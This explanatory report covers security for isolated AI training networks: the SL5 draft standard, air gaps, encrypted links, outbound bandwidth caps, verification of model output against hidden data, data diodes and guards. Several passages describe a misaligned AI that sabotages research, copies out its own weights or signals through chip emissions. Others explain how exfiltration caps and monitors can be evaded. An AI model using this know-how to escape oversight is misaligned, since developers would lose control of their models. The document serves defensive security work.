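# Isolated networks for AI training: air gaps, cross-domain transfer, encrypted links and what they cost

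## What is a training cluster's network, and who is it protected from?

An AI training cluster is a large group of accelerators (chips built for the arithmetic of AI training, such as GPUs) that all work on one model at the same time. No single chip can hold a large model, so the chips constantly exchange data over a network, which is as essential as the chips themselves. Intruders can also use this network to get into the cluster and take data out. Once on it, they can try to copy the model, read the research behind it or tamper with the training.

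A developer can protect a training cluster by cutting it off from outside networks, encrypting the traffic on its links, and forcing any data that must cross the boundary through devices that inspect it or let it flow only one way. Each of these measures reduces speed, adds upkeep or takes up researchers' time. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed public design that combines them. It is a draft proposal that no known developer meets in full.

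### One training step, link by link

Training text is stored as tokens, numbers that each represent a word or part of one. A leading text model trains on tens of trillions of tokens, which take up dozens of terabytes. In each server, an ordinary processor called the host reads a batch of tokens from storage and sends it to the accelerators. This traffic is light because processing each token takes far longer than delivering it.

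The heavy traffic starts inside the rack. Engineers commonly split each layer of the model across several accelerators, so each one computes only part of a result and must receive the other parts before it can continue. These exchanges happen many times within a single training step and run over the scale-up fabric, the very fast links that join accelerators within a server or rack, such as NVIDIA's NVLink.

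Meanwhile, other groups of accelerators, often in other racks, have processed different text with their own copies of the model. Each group computes gradients, numbers that give the direction and size of the change needed in each weight (a learned parameter of the model). The groups average their gradients over the scale-out fabric, the InfiniBand or Ethernet network that joins servers and racks into one cluster. They then all apply the same update and begin the next step. This kind of training is synchronous, and one failed node stalls the entire job, according to SNIA (2026), a storage industry association. A slow link slows the whole job, so even a small delay from encryption can matter.

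The cluster periodically saves its whole state to storage as a checkpoint, so that a crash loses hours of work instead of months. Two other networks carry no traffic from the training computation. One is a management network connected to a small controller in each server, which lets administrators switch machines on, update their firmware and read their temperatures even when the main operating system is down. The other consists of fibre links, which may run to other data centres and to researchers' offices.

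The table gives a bandwidth for each layer. The first three rows come from NVIDIA's specifications for the Vera Rubin NVL72, its current rack of 72 GPUs. NVIDIA adds both directions together, so the last column halves its figures. The storage row is a vendor's audited result from the MLPerf Storage v3.0 benchmark, which StorageReview reported as the headline checkpointing figure. The last two rows are ordinary port speeds, and a site can run many fibre channels side by side.

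| Layer | Bandwidth | One way, in gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Host to accelerators | 1.8 TB/s for one host and two GPUs | 7,200 |
| Scale-up fabric | 3 TB/s per GPU | 12,000 |
| Scale-out fabric | 0.45 TB/s per GPU | 1,800 |
| Storage | 877 GiB/s for a whole storage system | about 7,500 |
| Management network | 1 Gb/s per port | 1 |
| Link to another site | 400 Gb/s per optical channel | 400 |

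One GPU can thus send data to other GPUs in its rack 30 times as fast as a 400 Gb/s channel can carry data for an entire site. The full rack's combined rate is more than 2,000 times the channel's.

NVIDIA has published two figures for the scale-up fabric on this platform. An earlier description gave 3.6 TB/s per GPU, and the specification page does not explain its lower figure. StorageReview lists 1.8 TB/s for scale-up and 800 Gb/s for scale-out on the previous generation, the GB300, so measurements of encryption on older hardware were made on slower links than the ones developers now install.

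### What there is to steal or alter

The weights are the obvious target for theft, since whoever holds them can run the model without paying to train it. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 TB at two bytes per parameter, a common format. Checkpoints are several times larger. MLCommons, the consortium behind the storage benchmark, puts them at 105 GB for a model of 8 billion parameters, 912 GB for 70 billion, 5.29 TB for 405 billion and 15 TB for a trillion (Micron, a memory maker, gives 18 TB for the largest). Most of a checkpoint is optimizer state, the running averages of past gradients, which a thief would need to continue training but not to run the model.

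Two terabytes of weights would cross a single 400 Gb/s channel in 40 seconds. Over one 1 Gb/s management port, the copy would take about four and a half hours, so an intruder who went unnoticed overnight could still finish it. In *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the think tank IAPS, Grunewald and Brass Gershovich list the management network as a route out for weights, along with the main network and covert channels. They still consider weights unusually defensible, because nobody can memorise terabytes or pass them on in conversation.

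Limiting the volume of outgoing data helps protect weights but does little for research ideas, which can be far smaller. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes ideas ranging from a tuning trick of a few sentences to a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code, and finds no strong link between an idea's value and how hard it is to smuggle out. Whole codebases are larger, up to billions of lines at leading labs according to Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, but a thief rarely needs all of the code. At roughly 40 bytes a line, a pipeline of 50,000 lines is 2 MB, a millionth of the size of the weights above. A link that would take a year to transmit those weights would transmit the pipeline in about half a minute.

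Tampering is a separate danger from theft. Thiergart and colleagues count a model's inputs among the assets to protect, because an attacker could use them to poison the training or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a chosen trigger. They include outputs too, since a rival can train an imitation on a model's answers. An attacker might also want to stop or spoil the work. An incoming file of a few kilobytes can do as much harm as the loss of terabytes, so isolation has to control traffic in both directions.

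### RAND's levels and the attackers behind them

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) provides the usual scale for rating attackers and defences. RAND, a US research organisation, interviewed around 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government for the report. It defines five classes of attacker by the resources behind a single operation, and five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to withstand the matching class.

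| Level | Attacker | People | Time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | 1, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professionals | 1, broadly capable | Weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, and insiders | 10 | Months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state institutions, in standard operations | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

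Insiders are an awkward fit for the third row because they have far less money and expertise than a syndicate but start with access. RAND groups the two because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment.

The SL5 attacker is also more capable than its headcount and budget suggest. In the full definition, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint, the thousand people have expertise years ahead of anything public, use infrastructure and access that a state has developed over decades, and can intercept communications infrastructure. A developer designing a network against this attacker therefore has to assume that someone is recording the traffic on every cable outside its own walls.

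RAND says that a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, but is more cautious about SL5, where a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of its attackers. RAND's SL4 benchmark calls for isolated storage of weights, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, and trusted execution environments, which are hardware-protected areas whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. At SL5, all weights except those in production use sit on a network with no connection to the outside world. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Nevo, who led that study, later wrote that no existing facility or plan could both make full use of frontier systems and defend them against the states SL5 is meant to stop. Thiergart and colleagues aim to make SL5 attainable by 2028 or 2029.

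These levels are based on expert judgement, and the experts disagreed most about the highest ones. Some of RAND's interviewees thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The scale is useful as a shared vocabulary, but it does not measure how likely a given network is to survive an attack.

Thiergart and colleagues add the model itself as an attacker, which the table does not include. They treat a misaligned or compromised AI that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out as a kind of insider. They argue that most defences against states would also apply to it, though their first draft contains no measures specific to this threat.

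### Authenticated encryption

Encryption on fast links usually means AES-GCM, a form of authenticated encryption: it hides the data and also reveals any change made to it in transit. Sender and receiver share a secret key, K. The AES cipher turns any block of 128 bits into another block, in a way that nobody without K can predict. For each message the sender takes a number N that it has never used with this key, in practice the next value of a counter. It joins N to the block numbers 2, 3, 4 and so on, and runs AES on each. The results form a keystream S as long as the message P, and the sender combines the two bit by bit with the exclusive-or operation:

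C = P ⊕ S

The receiver generates the same S from K and N and recovers P with a second exclusive-or. The sender also attaches a tag, which is a 128-bit checksum. To compute the tag, the sender combines the encrypted message C with a second secret, H, derived from K, and masks the result with the AES output for N joined to 1. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards any message whose tag does not match.

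All of this fails if N ever repeats under one key. The keystream then repeats too, and an eavesdropper who has recorded both messages can cancel it out:

C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂

Anyone who knows or guesses one message can read the other. The masks on the two tags cancel in the same way, leaving an equation for H with few solutions, and an attacker who has found H can forge tags for altered messages. This is a practical risk on fast links. At 400 Gb/s with 1,500-byte packets, a 32-bit packet counter runs out in about two minutes, so the equipment needs either a longer counter or frequent new keys.

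### Red, black and the air gap

Security engineers use "red" for the side of a system that carries unencrypted protected data, and "black" for the side that carries such data only in encrypted form or not at all. An encryption device sits on the border, with a red port facing the cluster and a black port facing the outside cable. The two sides need separate wiring and some physical distance, because a red signal can leak faintly into a black wire beside it. Thiergart and colleagues apply the same colours to rooms and buildings. Staff may process or store protected information in a Red Zone, while a Black Zone has no network path to that information.

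How well two networks are separated depends on what would have to fail for data to pass between them. A firewall leaves them connected and filters traffic by rules, so a mistake in the rules or a flaw in the firewall's software can let unwanted traffic through. With logical separation, the networks share switches and cables but have no route between them. The switch configuration keeps their traffic apart, so an attacker who takes over a switch can connect them. A system behind a physical air gap has no cable, radio link or shared switch connecting it to outside networks, so someone has to carry data across or build a deliberate crossing. Even an air gap is no guarantee, and RAND includes digital access to air-gapped networks in its list of 38 ways to reach a model's weights.

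In AI security, the term "air-gapped" can also describe a network that extends beyond a single building. The one that Thiergart and colleagues propose may span several data centres and remote offices, joined by encrypted links. It has no connection to the internet, but where its cables run outside the premises, its isolation depends on the encryption devices at either end. The draft leaves open whether these long-distance links could withstand attacks by a state.

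## How is an air-gapped training network laid out?

Thiergart and colleagues published their draft in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, which wants AI labs to be able to switch on SL5 protection within six months of deciding to. The task force began in March 2025 as a project inside a US non-profit, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. About 100 people work on its technical side, including security engineers from AI labs, government specialists and data centre operators. The draft's acknowledgements list OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, with a note that being listed does not imply endorsement.

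The document is an overlay on SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that NIST, the US standards institute, maintains for federal systems. Many of these controls have blanks. One control, for example, requires an organisation to isolate certain components that support certain functions, and the organisation chooses both. An overlay fills in these blanks for a particular kind of system and adds guidance. Version 0.1 covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and vetted staff. The complete overlay would build on Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's rules for cloud systems that hold secret data.

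The task force updated the text on June 4, 2026 but kept the version number, and no later version appears to be public. The draft cites two of the task force's papers from November 2025, a preliminary *SL5 Novel Recommendations* and a framework for vetting staff. The team is now prototyping mock SL5 data centres, according to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a profile page from the research training programme MATS. The agenda for a workshop on AI data centre security organised by NIST (2026) included a talk by Thiergart on the overlay, followed by one from RAND on a standard for SL3.

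### A closed network with enclaves inside it

Under the draft, a developer develops, trains and internally uses its models only on a closed, multi-site network, which Thiergart and colleagues call the SL5 Network. Any machine with network access to protected information must be in a Red Zone, so a researcher's desk in San Francisco has to be in the same kind of hardened room as the servers.

The weight enclaves are inside this network and hold the most capable models and every machine that reads their weights. The draft sets no capability threshold, so the developer decides which models belong there. Four kinds of work take place in an enclave because they need direct access to the weights: training, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), inference (running a finished model) and mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings). Less sensitive models and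 ordinary research code stay in the wider network.

Experiments that AI models write and run also stay outside the enclaves. The draft's main use case is a lab close to fully automating its own AI research, where people could not fully review every piece of code before it runs. This code runs on confined machines with limited privileges, so faulty or malicious code has no direct access to the protected weights. But some valuable experiments need those weights. If a model proposes a better way to fine-tune itself, the code must go through the enclave's approval process before it can run.

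That process exists because an enclave runs only signed code. After staff test a program, an authorised person signs it with a secret key. The signature depends on a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single bit of the program. Before running the program, the accelerator recomputes the hash and checks the signature against it. If the two do not match, the program does not run. The host processor cannot override this check, so an intruder who has taken over the host still cannot load a program that copies out the weights. The draft also bans interactive coding environments inside enclaves, so many researchers cannot work there the way they normally do.

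A signature proves who approved a program, but not that the program is harmless. An intruder might also leak data by running individually harmless, approved operations in an unapproved order. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the accelerator's firmware could check each sequence of operations against an approved list, or that engineers could fuse small operations into larger ones and verify that these leak nothing, alone or in combination. It is not yet known whether either remedy would work for training and interpretability.

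An alternative is to stop changing the software. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes such a design, which also uses strict partitions and data diodes, hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. RAND thinks the design can be built with proven technology, but recommends it only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects because its restrictions make it unsuitable for general use. The design is also meant for serving finished models. People who train models change their code constantly, so a training enclave needs some way to let new programs in.

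Each enclave occupies a single facility. A developer may have enclaves at several sites but may not connect them directly by network. Large data transfers between them go on encrypted drives. These restrictions make it much harder to train one model across several sites.

### Shielded rooms and guarded cables

Electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals, and both these signals and its power consumption vary with the data it is processing. Someone with a sensitive receiver nearby, or a tap on the power line, may be able to recover some of the data, even if the network is disconnected. Nevo includes such leaked emanations in his list of attack routes. The US government calls the problem and its countermeasures TEMPEST.

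Thiergart and colleagues take their building rules from ICD 705, the directive under which US intelligence agencies build rooms for their most sensitive classified work. The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form one continuous barrier with radio shielding and soundproofing. Power-conditioning equipment prevents outsiders from learning anything from the power line. There are no windows unless a safety code requires them, and no wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Everyone enters through a vestibule with two interlocking doors, which stops an intruder from following someone in.

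Racks that process protected models in an enclave get a second layer, a shielded enclosure that weakens radio signals between 1 kHz and 10 GHz by 100 decibels, which cuts their power by a factor of ten billion. The enclosure is also a precaution against the model itself, since an advanced AI might learn to send out a message by varying its chips' emissions.

It is unclear how much of this a lab needs. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether weaker shielding would be enough, and whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. The parts of ICD 705 that apply also depend on the lab's aims. A lab worried only about stolen weights and keys has fewer rules to follow than one that also fears sabotage or the theft of research ideas. The lab's own security officer would certify the facility, and the draft leaves open whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

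Cables need protection where they leave a Red Zone. A protected distribution system is a hardened, alarmed conduit that makes it difficult to reach a cable unnoticed. US government practice requires one only for unencrypted traffic, but the SL5 draft requires one for all enclave traffic that leaves the Red Zone, including encrypted traffic between buildings. An eavesdropper could still record encrypted traffic in the hope of decrypting it later, or learn something from its volume and timing, and encryption does not stop someone from cutting the cable. A conduit is practical between neighbouring buildings, but protecting hundreds of kilometres of buried fibre this way would be far harder, so the design depends on encryption between cities.

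### Where the air gap is, and where it is not

Only some of the SL5 design's boundaries meet the usual definition of an air gap, which the MIT report *Securing Intelligence* also uses.

| Boundary | What may cross | What guards it | Strict air gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside world to SL5 Network | Screened outside data | No network connection, and a separate staging area | Yes, if staff carry the data across |
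| Site to site within the SL5 Network | Ordinary network traffic | Two encryptors from different suppliers | No |
| SL5 Network to enclave | Signed code and requests in, a limited volume of output back | Boundary devices and a bandwidth cap | No |
| Enclave to enclave | Encrypted drives | No direct network link | Only in part, as both connect to the SL5 Network |

The links between sites are the greatest departure from an air gap. A cable between two cities runs through ground and ducts, and often through equipment, that other people control. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) warn in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft NIST publication, that connecting data centres exposes their internal networks to public infrastructure. Attackers there can intercept traffic or insert themselves into a connection. Encryption hides the contents, but attackers can still send anything to the encryptor's outward-facing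 port, which a strictly air-gapped network would not have, and any flaw in the encryptor could let them in.

Thiergart and colleagues also call the enclaves "air-gapped subnetworks", although code and requests reach them through a managed connection. "Cryptographically isolated" would more accurately describe an SL5 Network that spans several cities. The distinction matters because an attacker can work on an encrypted link from a distance, for years, but has to get a person or an object into the building to cross an air gap.

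### The outbound bandwidth cap

Very little data can leave an enclave through its connection to the wider network, which limits the risk of having one. SP 800-53 control SC-7(10) requires an organisation to prevent data theft and to test whether its prevention works. Many of the usual techniques depend on recognising suspicious traffic. Thiergart and colleagues add an outbound bandwidth cap, a hardware limit on how much data can leave the enclave per second, which works even if every detector misses the theft.

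If a model has N parameters of b bits each and the cap is R bits per second, copying the model out takes at least

T = (N × b) / R

seconds. A trillion parameters of 8 bits each are 8 trillion bits. At 1 Mb/s they take 8 million seconds to leave, or about 93 days. The same line can carry roughly 31,000 text tokens a second at 4 bytes each, which is 2.7 billion tokens a day and far more than any research team could read. A 15 TB training checkpoint would need almost four years, hence the encrypted drives.

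In practice the line would carry less text than this. Each network packet has a header, typically 40 bytes or more, so sending each token in its own packet would limit a service to fewer than 3,000 tokens a second. To exceed that, a developer would have to collect tokens into larger packets. Inbound data also uses some outbound capacity, because common network protocols send back acknowledgements.

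The 1 Mb/s figure is an illustration, since the draft gives no number and lists the right threshold as an open question. The draft says the cap assumes that the protected model is much larger than the output people need from it. Where that is untrue, a developer needs other controls. The table shows how quickly the margin can shrink. Its last two rows assume that each AI agent or user receives 50 tokens a second and that the developer raises the cap to match.

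| Case | Bits to copy | Cap | Time to copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters, 8 bits each | 8 trillion | 1 Mb/s | 93 days |
| The same model, compressed tenfold | 0.8 trillion | 1 Mb/s | 9 days |
| 100 billion parameters, 8 bits each | 0.8 trillion | 1 Mb/s | 9 days |
| 1 trillion parameters, 10,000 agents | 8 trillion | 16 Mb/s | 6 days |
| 1 trillion parameters, 1 million users | 8 trillion | 1.6 Gb/s | 83 minutes |

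A thief who compresses the weights first can steal them much faster. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) examines this weakness but still ranks strict upload limits among the most straightforward and effective defences. A thief can also take different parts of the weights from different copies of the model. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 10,000 compromised servers that each leak a different ten-thousandth of the weights. A developer with several enclaves therefore has to add up the upload caps of all those that hold the same model. If ten enclaves were capped at 1 Mb/s each, a thief who had got into all of them would have the weights in nine days.

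The times in the table assume that the thief uses the whole line, which staff would notice because their own traffic would stop. A thief who used only a tenth of it would need two and a half years to copy the model in the first row. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a leak this slow may be worthless, because the model could be out of date by the time the copy is complete. Still, the SL5 attacker has years to work, and the 93 days needed with the whole line is short by comparison. Capping the line at 100 kb/s would make the copy take two and a half years even if the thief used all of it, and would still allow about 3,100 tokens a second for legitimate use.

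A developer can stay within a low cap in several ways. Thiergart and colleagues suggest placing the machines that need the most data inside the enclave, removing the model's reasoning text from its replies, and sending out aggregated results instead of raw ones. A model might also send out only the plan of an experiment for a less capable model outside to carry out. For systems that also produce speech or images, which need higher data rates, *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* proposes separating the language model from the servers that send the finished output to users, so that the link from the language model only has to carry text.

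Even with these measures, the network could not serve a million customers, and the SL5 Network has no publicly accessible part. Thiergart and colleagues expect the value of frontier models to come increasingly from a lab's own automated research and less from serving customers. The layout suits a lab where this is the case. A lab that also sells access to its best model has to keep a second copy of the weights on servers that customers can reach, and a thief would target that copy.

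### Shrinking and checking the output

Anthropic has adopted upload limits to protect its model weights. When it announced them in May 2025, it called them preliminary and did not disclose the cap, so an outsider cannot calculate how long they would delay a theft. Anthropic staff have since co-written research on two ways to strengthen such limits: making legitimate output smaller so the cap can be lower, and checking the output for hidden data.

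Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, studied how far model output can shrink. Their starting point is arithmetic coding, in which sender and receiver both run the same small language model. Before each token, the small model assigns a probability q to every possible next token, and the token that actually comes costs about

log₂(1/q) bits.

A token takes one bit to encode if the small model gave it a probability of one half, and almost no bits if that probability was near one. The small model also has to run outside the enclave, so the developer should pick one whose theft would do little harm.

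Gzip reduces most text to about a third of its size, and earlier methods based on language models reach about a tenth on text such as Wikipedia. Rinberg and colleagues made language-model compression twice as effective by fine-tuning small add-ons to the model for particular subjects. They reached about 3% by first asking the large model to shorten its answer. At that ratio, the 1 Mb/s line in the example could shrink to 30 kb/s and still deliver the same number of answers, and the 93 days would become more than eight years. However, the user receives a rewritten answer, and both sides need extra computing power.

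Their most extreme method works like the game of Twenty Questions. A small model outside the enclave drafts an answer and asks ten yes-or-no questions about it. The large model inside replies to each with one bit, so only ten bits leave the enclave. The small model does not have to send its questions, because an identical copy on the large model's side can generate the same ones. The team used Anthropic's Claude Haiku as the small model and Claude Opus as the large one. On problems that Haiku first got wrong and a larger model got right, the exchange corrected between 23% and 72% of Haiku's answers on easier benchmarks, and between 7% and 38% on harder ones.

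Much of this gain does not depend on the ten bits. In a control experiment, Haiku answered its own questions and received no information from Opus. It still corrected 19% of its wrong answers on school-level maths problems, compared with 23% with Opus's help. On harder competition problems from AIME, it corrected 11% alone and 7% with help. Opus helped more in geometry, raising the rate from 28% to 37%. A few bits can sometimes carry useful knowledge, but a lab could not yet rely on this method for most of its output.

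Compression leaves an intruder less room to hide data, and checking the output leaves even less. An intruder who controls an inference server could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking replies, a technique called steganography. Simple filters look for long strings of numbers or for text to which a language model assigns low probability, but a careful intruder can get past both.

The 2025 paper by Rinberg and colleagues contains a stronger test, which uses the fact that a model's word choices are nearly reproducible. To pick a token, many inference systems add a random number gₜ to the logarithm of each token's probability pₜ and choose the token with the highest total:

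chosen token = argmaxₜ (log pₜ + gₜ)

The random numbers come from a seed, so anyone with the same model, seed and text can repeat the calculation. A separate verification server does this for finished replies, processing all the tokens of a reply in parallel, which is typically three to ten times as fast as generating them one by one. If a token was generated correctly, it should score highest again, or very close to it, since tiny rounding differences between machines can change the order of nearly tied tokens. Hiding data in a reply requires choosing other tokens, so an intruder can avoid detection only by choosing between tokens that are nearly tied.

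In tests on a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, the check limited the information an intruder could hide to less than 0.5% of the output, which slows theft by a factor of more than 200. Stealing a 1 TB model from servers that send out 1,000 GB a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. (The paper has "Gb", but the result is only correct for gigabytes.) If the same factor applied to the earlier example, stealing the weights under a 1 Mb/s cap would take about 50 years. The false-alarm rate is below 1% in the paper's abstract and 0.01% elsewhere in the text, a difference that would matter to a team handling the alarms from millions of replies.

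That figure is optimistic for a training enclave. The largest model tested was far smaller than leading models, and the verification server must itself be trustworthy, so Rinberg and colleagues put it on isolated hardware with its own software. Their check covers only text that a model generates, but training enclaves also send out measurements, logs and experimental results, which a verifier cannot reproduce from a seed. Mathematical proofs that a computation was done correctly would require less trust, but for a model the size of Llama 2 they take hundreds to thousands of seconds per token.

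*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (October 2026) applies statistical tests designed for continuous monitoring. An ordinary test will eventually raise a false alarm if someone keeps checking the data, but anytime-valid tests keep their stated error rate however often someone checks, which suits a monitor that has to run for months.

### NIST's zones and the traffic inside the cluster

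NIST's own draft, SP 800-239, describes a more open kind of data centre. Guo and Tomlinson published it in July 2026 and invited comments until September 25. They start from high-performance computing, the supercomputers that scientists use for simulations, because NIST already has a reference architecture and an overlay for those. They divide an AI data centre into the same four zones:

- The computing zone contains the accelerators and the fabrics that join them.
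- The data storage zone holds training data, models and checkpoints.
- The access zone connects the data centre to users and outside networks.
- The management zone contains the systems that configure and monitor everything else.

These zones group equipment by function, whereas an SL5 enclave is defined by access to the weights. A single enclave would therefore contain computing, storage and probably some management equipment. The two designs differ most in the access zone. In Guo and Tomlinson's architecture, this zone receives requests from customers and exchanges data with external storage, outside connections that an SL5 Network does not have. Guo and Tomlinson expect the zone to face more threats than its equivalent in a supercomputer.

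Isolation is optional in the NIST draft. Guo and Tomlinson mention that some high-security data centres can limit the data rate of their gateways. This resembles the SL5 cap, but they give no number or method. They say operators sometimes need physical air gaps to keep training data untainted and legally compliant. For protection against intruders, they rely more on "zero trust", which requires every user, device and program to prove its identity continuously, even inside the network.

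SP 800-239 is a threat analysis that prepares for later guidelines, so an operator cannot yet comply with it. It excludes the building, power and cooling systems, supply chain and staff, which NIST plans to cover separately. Thiergart and colleagues spend much of their draft on those parts, so the two documents overlap less than their subjects suggest.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) identifies a problem for any design that relies on a strong outer boundary. It compares common security standards, including SP 800-53, with the needs of a data centre that one owner uses only to train frontier models. Most of those standards assume that the important traffic flows into and out of the data centre, where firewalls and similar tools can inspect it. In a training cluster, a very large volume of traffic flows between the machines inside, and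 the accelerator fabrics have no points at which to inspect it. Even on NVIDIA's previous-generation GB300, a rack of 72 GPUs at 800 Gb/s each can send about 58 terabits a second into the scale-out fabric. Monitoring tools that work in an office network may not keep up, and stopping a training run to investigate an alarm wastes expensive computing time.

An intruder already inside an enclave could thus move around unobserved and spoil the training, even if the bandwidth cap stopped him from taking the weights out. The Foundation for American Innovation is particularly concerned about the management network, from which a single break-in can spread across the cluster, and recommends guarding it as one of the most privileged systems on the site. Guo and Tomlinson point out that the small controllers on that network can also change firmware settings and control how each server starts. Version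 0.1 of the SL5 Standard has no control specific to these controllers. The foundation also wants operators to treat checkpoint storage as a highly privileged system, since each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model.

Until there is a standard for AI data centres, the foundation recommends overlays on SP 800-53, the form that Thiergart and colleagues chose a month later. Their draft protects traffic inside an enclave by encrypting the data between accelerators and letting the accelerators run only signed code. Devices in the middle of the fabric cannot inspect this traffic because they handle only encrypted data. The security of the enclave's interior then depends on the accelerators, and when the draft appeared, commercial chips did not meet its requirements. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation and code checks relied on a trusted execution environment in the host's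 processor, while the draft requires the accelerator to control both.

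## How does data get in and out of an isolated network?

An isolated training network still regularly needs datasets, software packages, security patches and new firmware from outside, and the developer needs to get results out. Security staff may also want to send logs to a monitoring centre elsewhere to help detect attacks.

Engineers call the more trusted network the high side and the less trusted one the low side. Moving data up can bring in malicious content, and moving it down can leak secrets. The Australian Signals Directorate's guide *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) also describes an attack in which malware enters the high side alongside legitimate data, then sends secrets down by the return path.

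A cross-domain solution moves data between the isolated network and an outside one under an enforced policy. It can use hand-carried drives, data diodes, guards that inspect each item, or a combination of these.

### Carrying drives across

*Birds of a Feather*, a talk from Sandia National Laboratories (Bachicha, 2022), classes carrying a drive between two networks, or "sneakernet", as a cross-domain transfer. The connection exists only while the drive is plugged in, so an attacker cannot probe it from a distance. But the Australian Signals Directorate warns that the drive still bridges the air gap while it is plugged in, and that attackers and insiders have used removable media to get past air gaps. A simple copying procedure also lacks content filters, a detailed audit trail and checks on where the data came from.

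According to Logiq, a British consultancy, a small isolated site may manage with tightly controlled drives and a scanning station where staff check each drive before it goes further. Larger programmes may automate the transfer. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, a US Defense Department briefing (Adam, 2024), includes among the reasons for automating that it reduces leaks and infections from removable media.

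Drives are well suited to moving large volumes of data. Carrying 100 TB to another building in an hour is equivalent to a transfer rate of 222 Gb/s, but copying the data on and off takes longer. At 10 Gb/s, each copy takes 22 hours, although staff can fill several drives at once. Encrypting the drives protects the data if someone loses one, but it doesn't protect against a malicious file that was already in the data. A scanning station can find such a file only after decrypting it.

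### Data diodes and the missing replies

A typical data diode is a single optical fibre with a light source at one end and a light detector at the other. The receiving end has no light source, so no software flaw or stolen password can make it send anything back. Ordinary network cards often do not transmit until they detect light from the far end, so the diode's maker has to supply a dummy signal or disable that check.

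The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which carries most file transfers, cannot work over a one-way diode. A TCP sender opens a connection by sending a request and waiting for a reply, which cannot come back through the diode. Even on an open connection, the sender can transmit only a limited amount of data before it needs an acknowledgement.

Engineers solve this by putting a proxy, a computer that handles connections on behalf of others, on each side of the diode. The low-side proxy accepts the file over an ordinary TCP connection and sends the acknowledgements itself. It then forwards the contents through the diode using the User Datagram Protocol (UDP), which expects no replies. The high-side proxy reassembles the file and delivers it over a new TCP connection. This arrangement, which the Australian Signals Directorate calls a protocol break, also improves security because malformed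 TCP packets designed to attack a machine on the high side stop at the low-side proxy.

The high-side proxy cannot ask for a lost packet again, so the low-side proxy adds spare data in advance. In the simplest scheme, it follows packets A and B with a repair packet R:

R = A ⊕ B

If A goes missing, the receiver recovers it as R ⊕ B. Stronger error-correcting codes, such as Reed–Solomon codes, turn k data packets into a group of n packets, and any k of those n are enough to rebuild the originals. A group fails only if it loses at least m = n − k + 1 packets. If the link loses each packet independently with a small probability p, the chance of that is about

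C(n, m) × pᵐ

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m packets from n.

A 100 TB dataset fills about 68 billion packets of 1,472 bytes each. If the link loses one packet in a million, it loses about 68,000 in total. Adding two repair packets to every 100 increases traffic by 2% and, if losses are independent, reduces the chance of any permanent loss in the whole transfer to about 1 in 8,600. Losses often come in bursts, for example when the receiver runs out of memory, so engineers spread each group's packets over time and limit the sender's speed. The receiver can use a hash sent with the file to check whether it arrived intact. If it did not, someone has to request another copy by a different route.

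Malware that enters through an inbound data diode cannot send secrets back through it, so it needs another way out to steal them. It can still sabotage the training, because a diode does not inspect the data it carries.

Diodes can also point outwards. Nexor's *The silent workhorse of cross domain assurance* describes a product that combines a guard with a diode to export security logs from classified networks, and OPSWAT's *Sending Logs, Alerts, and Telemetry Through a Data Diode* describes a similar system. Both companies sell the equipment they describe. An outbound diode stops attackers from getting in through the log connection, but it would carry stolen weights as readily as logs, so a training enclave would still need its bandwidth cap.

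For traffic in both directions, the Australian Signals Directorate recommends two physically separate paths, commonly a pair of diodes, with different filters on each. Some designs, which engineers call diode sandwiches, put two diodes in a row on the same path with an inspection zone between them.

### One file through a guard

A guard is the part that inspects. Suppose a lab wants to bring in a research paper as a PDF. A guard that follows the Australian guidance would process it roughly like this:

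1. It receives the file from an authenticated sender and ends the network connection there. It blocks everything that the policy does not explicitly allow.
2. It checks the file type from the contents, because an attacker can give any file a name ending in ".pdf".
3. It parses the file, separating it into text, images, fonts, scripts and so on. It extracts any embedded files and puts each one through the same process.
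4. It builds a new file in a simpler format, for example plain text with uncompressed images, and discards the original.
5. It filters the new file, comparing it with a strict definition of what the format may contain. For exports, it also checks sensitivity labels and searches for forbidden words.
6. It logs the sender, the outcome of each check and the decision.
7. It releases the file, or holds it until a person approves it.

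If any step fails, the file stays where it is.

The Australian Signals Directorate considers rebuilding files more effective than detecting malware, since the guard does not have to recognise an attack to remove it. Everfox, which sells guards, claims that its version removes even attacks that exploit unknown flaws. That is plausible for code hidden in a PDF's structure. But a rebuilt file has to keep the original's meaning, so false or manipulative text written to poison a model would pass through unchanged.

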